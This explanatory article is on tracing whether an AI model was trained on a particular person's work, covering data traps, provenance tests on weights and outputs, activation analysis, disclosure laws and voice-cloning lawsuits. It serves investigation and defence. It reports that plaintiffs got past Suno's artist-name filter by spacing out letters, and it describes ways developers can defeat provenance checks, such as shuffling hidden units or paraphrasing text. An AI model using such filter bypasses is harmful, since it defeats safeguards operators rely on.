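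Developers also commonly remove repeated passages, which would delete a trap that recurs word for word. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "fuzzy" traps, which vary slightly from one copy to the next so that this filtering misses them. It acknowledges that a developer who knows about traps and wants to remove them probably can. *LexiMark* (2025) hides its mark by replacing selected words with rarer synonyms, leaving no odd string to search for.

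Rewriting the text is the most serious threat to a planted mark. Huang and colleagues' mark weakened only modestly when they deleted random words or substituted synonyms. But a company that had another model paraphrase every page before training would probably destroy the novelist's choices of wording. Failing to find a mark is therefore weak evidence that the company didn't use the book.

### What the company wrote down

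Records can show things that a mark can't, such as who chose the books and why. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, for example, Anthropic's internal records showed which pirate libraries the company had downloaded.

An investigator can start with the dataset documentation, where a careful developer records where each file came from, who collected it and under what licence. On model-sharing sites, the documentation is usually a description written by the uploader, who can leave out anything. Ogbogu Kalu named Hollie Mengert in his description, but an uploader who wanted to avoid a complaint wouldn't.

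Purchase and scraping logs show how the company got the work. A single invoice for eight e-books by one author, bought the week before a training run, would be good evidence that the company trained on the books and meant to target that author. The novelist can also check her own website's server logs for crawlers, although a visit shows only that someone copied a page.

If the company fine-tuned through another firm's service, that firm may have the most useful records. A fine-tuning job record typically identifies the customer's account, the base model, the uploaded file, the number of passes and the finished model, so it can link the "literary voice" that subscribers use to one particular file. Even without the file, the bill may help. The novelist's eight novels total 640,000 words, or roughly 850,000 tokens, so three passes would use about 2.5 million tokens. A bill for about that many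 tokens would be consistent with training on her novels, but also with training on any other text of that length.

Service providers and their customers delete old files, so the novelist's lawyer should demand that both preserve their records before she publicly accuses the company.

### Whether disclosure laws would reveal the fine-tuning set

Laws that require developers to describe their training data mostly cover large general models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosures should have few false negatives, so that a developer who reports not using some data probably didn't use it. Existing laws fall far short of that standard for a small set of one person's work.

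Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but it need not list individual works. The Commission's guidelines extend this duty to a company that modifies someone else's model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Training a base model on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly six million times the computation of three passes through the novelist's books, so the writing service would not have to publish a summary for its clone.

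California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is more promising because it expressly covers fine-tuning. Developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it. They must list the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether they were bought or licensed. An entry such as "contemporary literary fiction, purchased as e-books" might be enough to comply without identifying the novelist, but it would contradict the company's statement that it only prompts a general model.

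The proposed federal TRAIN Act would help the novelist more. Under the bill, a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on her work could obtain a subpoena for records that identify the works used. If the developer didn't comply, a court would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise. The novelist could ask about eight named books instead of having to interpret a summary. The bill would help a chess coach less, because she may not own any copyright in her moves.

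### Inspection under a court order

During a lawsuit, a court can order the company to let the other side's experts examine the training data. This is slow for a large base model. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* told the court in its case against OpenAI that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching the data on machines OpenAI provided. They also said OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results.

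A fine-tuning set is far easier to search. The novelist's eight books take up about four megabytes as plain text, and an expert can search for every sentence in minutes. The expert should search for her text rather than file names, which are easy to change, and should include near matches in case the company paraphrased the books. If the set contains hired imitations, the instructions to the writers are the key evidence.

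The company might hand over the wrong file, by mistake or on purpose. To check, the expert can use the recorded settings to fine-tune several copies of the same base model on the file, then compare them with the model subscribers use. Training involves some randomness, so the copies won't match that model exactly. But if the subscribers' model predicts the novelist's published pages much better than the copies do, the company probably trained it on something it hasn't handed over.

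## Examining the model's weights and finding its base model

Investigators can sometimes get the model file, because someone has published it on a model-sharing site or a court has ordered the company to hand it over. The text published with a model sometimes names the person it imitates, and the weights can show which base model the developer started from.

### Listings, trigger words and file headers

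People who share models publicly often name the person imitated, since other users search by name. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai in data up to December 2024, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. These models generate pictures of a person rather than imitations of the person's work, but their makers usually named them after the person. Makers of style models do the same. For example, *Customization under Fire* (2026) describes an adapter named "Clyde_Caldwell" that imitates Clyde Caldwell's fantasy illustrations.

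A person's name in a listing is direct evidence that the uploader meant to clone that person, although an uploader could use a famous name just to attract downloads. Some uploaders identify the person only indirectly. When Hawkins and colleagues sorted 15,349 models by hand, they counted a model named "Walter White" as a model of the actor who played that character. An investigator looking for clones of the novelist should also search for her titles and characters.

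Trigger words are often less informative. *What Lurks Within?* reports that many of the trigger words on Civitai aren't English words. Sample outputs are useful for a first comparison, but the uploader has probably chosen the best ones.

An adapter file may reveal more than its listing, because some training programs add a text header with the training settings, details of the picture set and counts of the words in the captions. The free tool *lora inspector* prints the most common tags and the dataset details. Suppose the illustrator's expert downloads an adapter named "Harbour Mood", whose listing doesn't mention the illustrator. The header records 41 pictures in a folder with her surname, and her initials appear in all 41 captions. That would be good evidence that the adapter was trained on her work and meant to copy her style, and the uploader may not have known the file contained it.

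Most adapters have no such header. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study on detecting adapters made to generate child abuse images, surveyed 63,288 image adapters from one platform. About 21% had a detailed header, and all of those were made with the same training program. A header can be missing for innocent reasons. In Shaiktit's thread *No metadata found*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the cause was an older training script that had no option to store the data.

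Anyone can delete or rewrite a header, so a missing one is almost no evidence either way. If the header names the illustrator, the expert should check that the adapter produces her style and that the recorded settings fit the file. For example, the recorded rank should match the rank shown by the dimensions of the adapter's matrices.

### Why the base model matters

A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that shows which base model it came from, but not whom it imitates. If a company made clones of the novelist and of Haruki Murakami from the same base, both would have the same fingerprint. A behavioural fingerprint would also match if the writing service were only giving that base model careful instructions, as it claims.

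The expert still needs to identify the base model, which is the reference in the training tests and the starting point for test clones.

If the company has said it uses one general model and the fingerprint points to another, at least that part of its account is wrong. If every weight in the service's file is identical to the published base model's, nobody has fine-tuned that file, and the expert only has to check whether the service loads a separate adapter alongside it.

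### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, whose order depends on the random weights the model had when training started. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps their order. Unit 812 of a fine-tuned model should therefore still be most similar to unit 812 of its base, while its closest match in an unrelated model could be at any position.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. It pairs each unit $i$ in one model with a similar unit $\pi(i)$ in the other, choosing the pairs that give the greatest similarity overall. It then computes the rank correlation

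$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of units. If a layer had four units and the test swapped only the second and third, the sum would be 2 and $r$ would be 0.8. For models trained from independent random starts, the pairing is just a random shuffle and $r$ is usually close to zero. Statisticians know how $r$ varies under random shuffling, so the test gives a valid $p$-value whatever data the models trained on. The test then combines the $p$-values from all the layers.

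The researchers applied it to 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, which make 210 pairs, and it flagged all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the comparisons with Meta's Llama 2. The third column is the logarithm of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' next-token probabilities, so a lower number means more similar predictions.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Derived from Llama 2? | Difference in predictions | $p$-value from the weights |
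|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | −10.87 | below $10^{-300}$ |
| Code Llama | Yes | −10.62 | below $10^{-300}$ |
| Llemma | Yes | −10.24 | below $10^{-300}$ |

The original Llama's predictions are closer to Llama 2's than those of any of the three real descendants, but the weights easily separate descendants from non-descendants. Llemma's developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, about 300,000 times as many as three passes through the novelist's eight books, so a clone of her should be easy to trace from its weights. The test also found no relationship between two models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random starts, so sharing training data did not cause a false alarm. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related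 to the largest version of Llama 2.

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version for models whose layers use two paired weight matrices. Shuffling the rows of one matrix apparently changes the output unless the other is shuffled the same way. The second version matches the two models' units twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the results agree. It still recognised a Llama 2 descendant after the researchers replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch. It doesn't give exact $p$-values, but its scores on 141 unrelated pairs of models were distributed much as $p$-values should be.

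Neither version of the test can distinguish a model's base from another model fine-tuned from the same base. If the writing service and another company both fine-tuned Llama 2, the test would flag their models as related to each other as well as to Llama 2. An expert who used the other company's model as the reference would mix the effects of the two fine-tunings. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes a finer comparison, which breaks each weight matrix into a set of directions and their strengths. The strengths distinguish model families, and the directions help to distinguish closely related models.

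If the developer merged a LoRA adapter into the base, simple subtraction may settle the question. The published matrix is $W=W_0+BA$, so subtracting the right base leaves

$$W-W_0=BA,$$

which has a rank no higher than the adapter's, perhaps 8 or 16. Subtracting a sibling or an unrelated model would usually leave a matrix of much higher rank. The expert can therefore recover the combined change $BA$ from a model that appears to have no adapter, although rounding in the stored weights will blur the result.

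A separate adapter file contains only $B$ and $A$, so Zhu and colleagues' test has no base weights to compare. But the listing usually names the base. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* could identify the base model's family from the listing for 98.1% of its adapters. The matrices' dimensions also rule out any base they don't fit.

### Comparing the models' replies

The novelist's expert may be able to query the suspect model only as a subscriber. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that works with this access. The tester gives the suspect model and every candidate base the same short random prompts, and counts how often each candidate's next token matches the suspect's. The tester uses prompts with no obvious continuation, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. Unrelated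 models serve as controls.

As an invented example, suppose the service's next token matches model A's on 46% of 3,000 prompts, model B's on 43%, and no other model's on more than 35%. Chance would typically shift the gap between A and B by about 1.3 percentage points, so a three-point gap is probably real. The test identifies A as the base only if its lead over every other model is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

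Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were correct. Using more prompts caught more real descendants but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect weaker similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on the other. The expert should therefore include every plausible base model, not just the one the company favours.

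Choosing prompts on which the candidates disagree reduced the number needed from 3,000 to 500. The researchers didn't test the method against developers who deliberately disguise a model's origin.

Hidden instructions can change a commercial service's replies, which also makes its base model harder to identify. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test meant to recognise the same underlying model under different deployment settings. The test needs token probabilities from the candidate base model, but only text from the suspect model. It assumes that the operator isn't detecting the test questions and altering the answers, which may not hold once the novelist's lawyer has contacted the company.

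The service may also have started from a model already fine-tuned on fiction by someone else, or from several models merged together. Naming a single source would then be misleading. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) instead returns a set of models designed to contain all the true sources with at least a chosen probability.

Image models are harder to trace from their output. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) presents LineagePrint, which compares sets of generated images with fingerprints of known base models. Its distance measure had an AUC of 0.92 for deciding whether a model belonged to a given base's family. It usually traced lightly fine-tuned models to the right base but rarely did so for heavy style fine-tunes, and a strong clone of the illustrator could easily be a heavy fine-tune. If her expert finds no match, that is therefore weak evidence that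 the company built its own model. The expert also has to generate the reference pictures at the same resolution as the service's covers and put them through the same upload process.

### Using the order of the training data

Similar replies can mislead, because models trained separately on similar data sometimes behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a test based on the random order in which a base model saw its training texts. Memorisation is slightly stronger for recent examples than for earlier ones, and some of that pattern survives fine-tuning. A model trained separately, even on the same texts, should not show stronger memorisation of the ones that came late in the base model's order.

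The tester measures the suspect model's log-probability for each of many training texts and subtracts that of an unrelated reference model. The test statistic is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these differences and the texts' positions in the training order. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but for small values the strength of the evidence grows roughly as

$$t\approx\rho\sqrt n,$$

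where $n$ is the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 gives a $t$ of only 1 with 10,000 texts, which is no evidence at all, but a $t$ of 10 with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The $p$-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six of these models. The three weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. The test also worked when the researchers estimated the probabilities from the models' replies. They found that a widely used Pythia model had almost certainly been trained on a different version of the data from the one given in its official documentation.

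The random shuffle of the training data guarantees the test's false positive rate, as the random draw does for a planted mark. But the tester must know the training order, which commercial developers rarely publish, so the novelist's expert might have to ask the base model's developer to run the test. The developer may be willing if the writing service has broken the model's licence. It could let outsiders check the result by disclosing only the order of the Wikipedia pages.

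Another version needs only pages of the suspect model's output. The tester repeats the last part of the base model's training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model predicts the pages better than the retrained copies do. With 640 tokens from an unmodified 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median $p$-value was about 0.001. In experiments with toy models, this version stopped working when the number of fine-tuning documents reached 1% of the number in the base model's original training set. The novelist's books would make up far less than 1% of a large model's training data, but nobody has tried the method on a clone.

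### Reading the change in activations

With both models in hand, the expert can look at what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text. They ran each fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in a middle layer:

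$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\bigr).$$

The average difference reflected the subject of the training data, even though the web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers interpreted it in two ways. The first method finds the words it most resembles, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model trained to express a love of cats. The second adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the activations while the model responds to an unrelated prompt. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced something like a cake recipe.

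The researchers then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models was trained on. With at most five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The method worked about as well when comparing a fine-tuned assistant with the raw model it came from, so it may still help an expert who has identified the right model family but not the exact starting version.

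None of the 33 models imitated a person. They had learned false facts, bad advice, a fondness for cats or a secret word, and the agent earned points for naming the content of the training data. In the novelist's case, the method might produce words about fishing boats and harbours, which would fit many other writers. The names of her minor characters would be much better evidence. It is unknown whether the method can detect her habits with common words, and the researchers left such words out of their list of relevant words.

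Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting to what all the training examples have in common. Eight novels with similar settings might well leave such a trace, but a developer can weaken it by mixing in other text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the training set reduced the trace substantially. When there was as much unrelated text as training text, the agents' average scores no longer exceeded the level for naming the general subject. The expert should try the method on a test clone and a blind model before relying on it.

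### Recognising an artist from an adapter

One experiment did use models each trained on one person's work. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) made 30 adapters for each of 140 historical artists, each trained on 15 paintings. They treated each adapter's weights as one long list of numbers, reduced it to about 150 numbers that captured the main differences, and used a program to group the adapters without artist labels.

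The groups matched the artists almost perfectly. On adapters not used to build the method, the score was 96.5%, where 100% is a perfect match and zero is what random grouping would give. The best measure based on pictures scored 89%, even though it used the real training paintings. Each adapter had its own random trigger word, and the captions almost never contained an artist's name, so the weights must have reflected the pictures themselves. The method could also match adapters trained on the same artist's work when their training sets had no paintings in common.

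The illustrator's expert could apply this to "Harbour Mood" by training adapters on her work and on the work of similar illustrators, then checking which ones the suspect adapter most resembles. The expert wouldn't have to guess the trigger word or generate any pictures. But every adapter in the main experiment had the same base model, rank and training settings. Adapters on public sites vary in all of these, so the expert would have to match the suspect adapter's as closely as possible, which would be much easier if its header had survived.

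The layers the developer trained also matter. In the researchers' preliminary tests, the score fell to 67% when they used only the layers that connect the picture to the prompt. Hobbyists often train only those layers to save computing power.

The number of training pictures affects the weights too. Adapters trained on three paintings had different weights from those trained on 15 by the same artist, and correcting for this difference improved matching by about 5%. The expert should therefore train test adapters on picture sets of several sizes. The researchers didn't try to estimate the size of an unknown set, so the expert can't yet use this difference to determine whether a developer used three of the illustrator's covers or all eight.

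However, a teacher and apprentice with similar styles appeared close together in the researchers' map of the adapters. No one has tested whether the weights can be used to tell an adapter trained on the illustrator's own covers from one trained on hired imitations. No one has published a comparable experiment on adapters that imitate individual writers, either.

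## Legal claims over a cloned voice or identity

American courts protected singers from human imitators decades before a model could be trained on a voice. Someone whose voice has been cloned can therefore bring several kinds of claim without proving that a model was trained on it, though a few other kinds depend almost entirely on that proof. The novelist's lawyer should know which claims require it before paying an expert to test the read-aloud feature.

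### Midler, Waits and other human sound-alikes

In the 1980s, an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and her agent refused. The agency instead hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had permission to use the song, but in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states held that Midler could sue. Under California law, an advertiser commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

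The singer Tom Waits, who refused advertising work on principle, won a similar case against the snack company Frito-Lay in 1992. The company's advertising agency had hired a musician who performed Waits's songs and had him imitate Waits in a radio advertisement for Doritos. The appeals court upheld an award of more than $2 million, most of it meant to punish the companies. It also accepted a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, because listeners could have thought Waits endorsed the product.

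Both cases depended on resemblance and intent, and neither involved training a model. The same is true of a suit Johnny Cash's estate brought against Coca-Cola in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice* (2025) reports the estate's allegation that an agency hired a tribute singer to make a football advertisement sound as much like Cash as possible. GW Law identifies the singer as Shawn Barker.

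In David Greene's case over NotebookLM, Google argued that *Midler* applied only to human performers. The federal judge disagreed when he sent the case back to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), he read *Midler* as a rule about imitating a voice, whether a person or a machine does it.

His reasoning also means that a lawyer has to be careful about how to use evidence of training in a complaint. Federal copyright law can override a state-law claim that is really about copying a recording, and Greene avoided this by basing his claims on the voice itself. If the novelist alleged only that the company had trained on her audiobooks, the company would have a stronger argument that copyright law governs the whole dispute.

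Evidence of training is still useful in a *Midler* claim. If the company says it hired a narrator who happens to sound like the novelist, proof that it trained its model on the novelist's recordings would undermine that defence.

### How two actors found their voices for sale

In June 2023, the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage heard a podcast host interview a chatbot that spoke in Lehrman's voice. They traced the voice to Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. Lovo offered a clone of Lehrman's voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and one of Sage's under the name "Sally Coleman".

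In 2019 and 2020, people using pseudonyms on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200 for short recordings. *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami) reports that the buyers promised not to use the recordings commercially and turned out to be Lovo employees or founders. The actors therefore had unusually clear evidence, in messages and payments, linking their recordings to the company, and didn't need a statistical test.

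They sued in federal court in New York. In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, which tests whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

| Claim | What the actors had to show | Ruling | Importance of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York right of publicity | Commercial use of a recognisable voice without consent | Goes ahead | Not required, but relevant to the time limit |
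| Breach of contract | An agreed limit on using the recordings, which Lovo broke | Goes ahead | Part of the alleged breach |
| New York consumer protection | A materially misleading practice that caused harm | Goes ahead | None |
| Copyright in a recording Lovo played publicly | Use of Sage's actual recording beyond its licence | Goes ahead | None |
| Copyright in recordings used for training | Copying of the recordings during training | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The whole claim |
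| Copyright in the clones' speech | Reproduction of the original recordings | Dismissed | Not enough to save the claim |
| Trademark law, false association | A voice that identifies the source of a product, and likely confusion | Dismissed | None |

The claim over the clones' speech failed because copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds. A new recording that imitates them doesn't infringe, however close it is. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) quotes the judge as saying the actors were in effect asking for copyright in "their voices qua voices".

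The training claim instead failed because the actors didn't explain in their complaint, "even at a very high level of generality", how training had copied the recordings. The judge thought they could easily correct this. They might, for example, allege that Lovo saved the files on its servers, cut them into clips and made further copies while training the model. The court appears to have made no further ruling on this claim by early December 2026.

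Trademark law protects signs that identify where a product comes from. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* explains that Lovo was selling the voices as the product itself, so they didn't identify its source. Waits had a stronger claim because Frito-Lay used an imitation of his voice to sell crisps. The novelist would have the same problem as the actors if subscribers paid only for the read-aloud voice. She might have a better claim if the company used that voice in advertisements that made people think she endorsed the service.

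### Why the New York publicity claim survived

New York's statute forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without consent. It doesn't require the person to be famous, so it suits a narrator better than *Midler* does. Lovo's use of invented names didn't defeat the claim, because the actors alleged that people could recognise the voices as theirs. Professionals used to judging small differences in tone and delivery had called the clones replicas.

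Lovo pointed out that New York had amended its law in 2021 to protect dead performers from digital replicas, and argued that living people must therefore have no such protection. The judge rejected this, finding that the law already covered the living.

Lovo argued that the statute's one-year time limit had expired. According to Levi and colleagues, the judge accepted that the limit was one year but noted that Lovo had trained its model on the actors' voices, and so was arguably replicating them each time the model generated a new clip.

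The same reasoning could apply to a service that attaches a stored ten-second clip of the novelist to every request, since this also produces new speech in her voice, but the judge didn't have to decide that. He also didn't have to decide how the statute treats a different narrator with a naturally similar voice, because Lovo's clones came from the actors' own recordings. The novelist would therefore be safer with evidence of training, even though the statute doesn't list it as something she must prove.

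The consumer-protection claim depended on Lovo's statement to customers that it could offer full commercial rights to the voices. The judge accepted that customers might have received something worth less than Lovo promised. In an older dispute, a fan claimed that an impersonator had sung songs on a posthumous Michael Jackson album. D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* reports that the California Supreme Court allowed consumer-protection law to cover the record company's marketing claims about the songs' authenticity.

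### Jason Isbell and other musicians against Suno

Suno sells a model that generates complete songs from short prompts. In August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued the company in federal court in Massachusetts. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), they accuse Suno of selling access to their identities. They make no copyright claim and say they don't own any genre or style.

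The main evidence in the class action against Suno is a series of prompts containing only a musician's name. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the prompt "jason isbell" produced "Paper Bell", an Americana song that the plaintiffs say imitates his clear voice and country twang. "Lonnie Rashid Lynn", the real name of the rapper Common, produced reflective hip-hop. Suno's filter blocked some famous names, but the plaintiffs got past it by putting spaces between the letters. Michael Jackson's name, entered this way, produced "Glovebox Moonwalk", with lyrics about a glove and the moonwalk. The plaintiffs argue that, because they entered only a name, anything in the output that identifies the musician must come from Suno's design and training.

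This is good evidence that the system associates the names with particular musicians, but weaker evidence that it was trained on their recordings. A language model could write those lyrics after reading about Jackson, without processing any of his singing. Suno's message that it has replaced an artist's name with similar styles may mean only that the company keeps a list of names. The singing is stronger evidence of training on recordings, because a model can't learn exactly how Tom Waits sounds by reading about him.

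Suno says its current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of musical characteristics. An expert could test this with the name "buddy guy", from which alone Suno produced a blues song and a description that included a slow shuffle, an overdriven guitar and raw male vocals. The expert could generate 100 songs from the name and 100 from that description, then compare the singing with recordings of Guy and of other Chicago blues singers. If 40 songs made from the name, but only six made from the description, passed a similarity threshold that the other singers rarely reach, the name would be adding something missing from the description. Similar counts would support Suno's account, provided the description shown to users is the one its model received.

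The expert would have to report every song. The complaint presents a selection of the plaintiffs' examples and doesn't give the share of name prompts that produced no resemblance.

Suno has said it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, so its earlier models almost certainly used recordings by well-known musicians. The dispute is about whether Suno linked those recordings to performers' names. The complaint alleges that it did "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they expect to prove later. Suno says it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training metadata. That could be true even if the model learned the names from song titles, lyrics or written descriptions, so the training files would be the best evidence.

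The plaintiffs rely on *White v. Samsung* (1992) to show that an imitation doesn't have to be exact. Samsung had advertised its products with a robot in a wig and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. The appeals court allowed the programme's hostess, Vanna White, to pursue her claim even though nobody would have mistaken the robot for her. If the Massachusetts court takes a similar view, the plaintiffs may be able to rely on the name, song, description and cover picture together. A voice score alone would then measure only part of what they have to prove.

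Suno argues that naming an artist to describe a style is protected speech, as Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. It also argues that entering a prompt is the user's act and that nobody owns a style. The plaintiffs reply that Suno built the feature before any user typed a name, and that the company pays marketers who publish tutorials on getting around the filter.

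On November 24, 2026, sixteen more musicians and estates, including The Chicks, joined the suit, bringing the number of named plaintiffs to 20. The new complaint also covers version 6 of Suno's model. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that Suno says it built this version from scratch using only licensed music. The plaintiffs argue that a record company can license a recording without licensing the performer's identity. They say version 6 still responds to names, producing accordion-led folk-punk when given Franz Nicolay's name and trombone salsa when given Willie Colón's.

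The next day, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) explains that the motion addressed the old complaint, which the new one had already replaced. Suno can make the same arguments again, so the ruling was less of a victory than some headlines suggested.

### Voiceprints and the narrators' suits

The musicians also sued under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which generally requires a company to get written permission before collecting a person's voiceprint. They define a voiceprint as the vocal characteristics that can identify someone. They allege that Suno measured and stored singers' pitch contours, breath dynamics and formants (the resonances that help give a voice its sound). A group led by the songwriter David Woulard had brought voiceprint, publicity and copyright claims against Suno in Illinois in October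 2025.

A voiceprint claim depends on how the company handled the data. A company could break this law even if its model never imitates anyone recognisably. It could also sell a perfect imitation legally under this law if it hired a sound-alike who had signed the form. The best evidence is the code and stored data from the company's training process. If the company computed a voice embedding for the novelist and stored it under her name, she would have a strong argument that it had made a voiceprint. The musicians also cite Suno's consent screen, where the company tells users that data from a voice they upload "may be considered biometric information".

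Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. In late July 2026, both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Such claims are harder to prove from the finished product than a claim that a model imitates someone's voice, because a company can use a narrator's recordings to improve pronunciation without its model sounding like the narrator. Cai and colleagues' test for speakers in the fine-tuning data might help if the model accepts a reference recording, but it hasn't been shown to work on a model's original training data.

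### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the Presley suit

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, took effect in July 2024. It protects a sound that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice, whether real or simulated. A claimant can therefore sue over an imitation without proving that a model was trained on their voice. Anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission can also be liable under the act.

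That second rule fits a model that clones one person better than it fits a general music generator. A voice model fine-tuned only on the novelist's audiobooks has little purpose other than to produce her voice, and showing that it was trained this way would help establish that purpose. Suno, by contrast, can say that its model makes every kind of music and that imitating Elvis Presley is a small part of what it can do.

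Presley's rights holders sued Suno in federal court in California on November 6, 2026, under the ELVIS Act and copyright law. They submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, according to *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026). The complaint calls the examples "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness". *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) argues that this evidence is more concrete than Isbell's because a court can play the songs.

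Suno says it doesn't allow prompts for specific artists and has outside firms screen uploaded audio and lyrics for misuse. Song (2026) reports for the South Korean site Wikitree that, according to the rights holders, lyrics containing Presley's name are enough to produce his voice. If that is right, the filter has a serious gap. A test of the claim should also use the same lyrics with a different name, since a 1950s-style rock and roll song might produce a Presley-like voice anyway.

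It is hard to tell from a model's convincing Elvis voice whether it was trained on Presley's recordings, because thousands of people imitate him and the model could have learned from tribute acts. That would be a good defence against a claim of copying his recordings, but it would do little against an ELVIS Act claim, provided listeners identify the voice as Presley's. His rights holders also want Suno to destroy unauthorised copies of their works, including those in its datasets, and for that they will need evidence of what the datasets contain.

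### The NO FAKES Act and other replica laws

Vermeer notes that Congress has considered a national rule, the NO FAKES Act, for three years without passing it. The version introduced in 2025 would give people the right to control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A claimant would have to show that the replica was readily identifiable, but not which recordings the developer used. Like the ELVIS Act, the bill would also cover some tools, in this case those designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people.

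Taylor Swift, Lionel Richie and the Backstreet Boys have tried to register trademarks on their voices. If other courts follow the *Lovo* ruling, such trademarks may do little to stop a company that sells a cloned voice as its product.

Illinois's publicity statute has expressly covered unauthorised digital replicas since January 2025. A California law that took effect at the same time covers contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause may be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The novelist has reason to check her old audiobook contracts, since the company may say that her publisher gave it permission.

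### Rulings abroad

Courts elsewhere have also tended to ask whether people recognise the voice. In August 2025, a Berlin court ruled for Manfred Lehmann, the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, against a YouTuber who had used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos. The court awarded him €4,000 as the licence fee he could have charged. Lehmann didn't have to show how the model was trained.

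In Tokyo, the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked a court to order TikTok to remove more than 180 videos narrated in an AI version of his voice. The defence said the voice only sounded like his. In September 2026, the presiding judge compared a person's voice to a portrait and said that using it with the obvious intention of exploiting its commercial appeal could infringe publicity rights (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). But Tsuda lost because the account had already closed and there was nothing left to remove. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the court didn't decide whether anyone had infringed Tsuda's rights.

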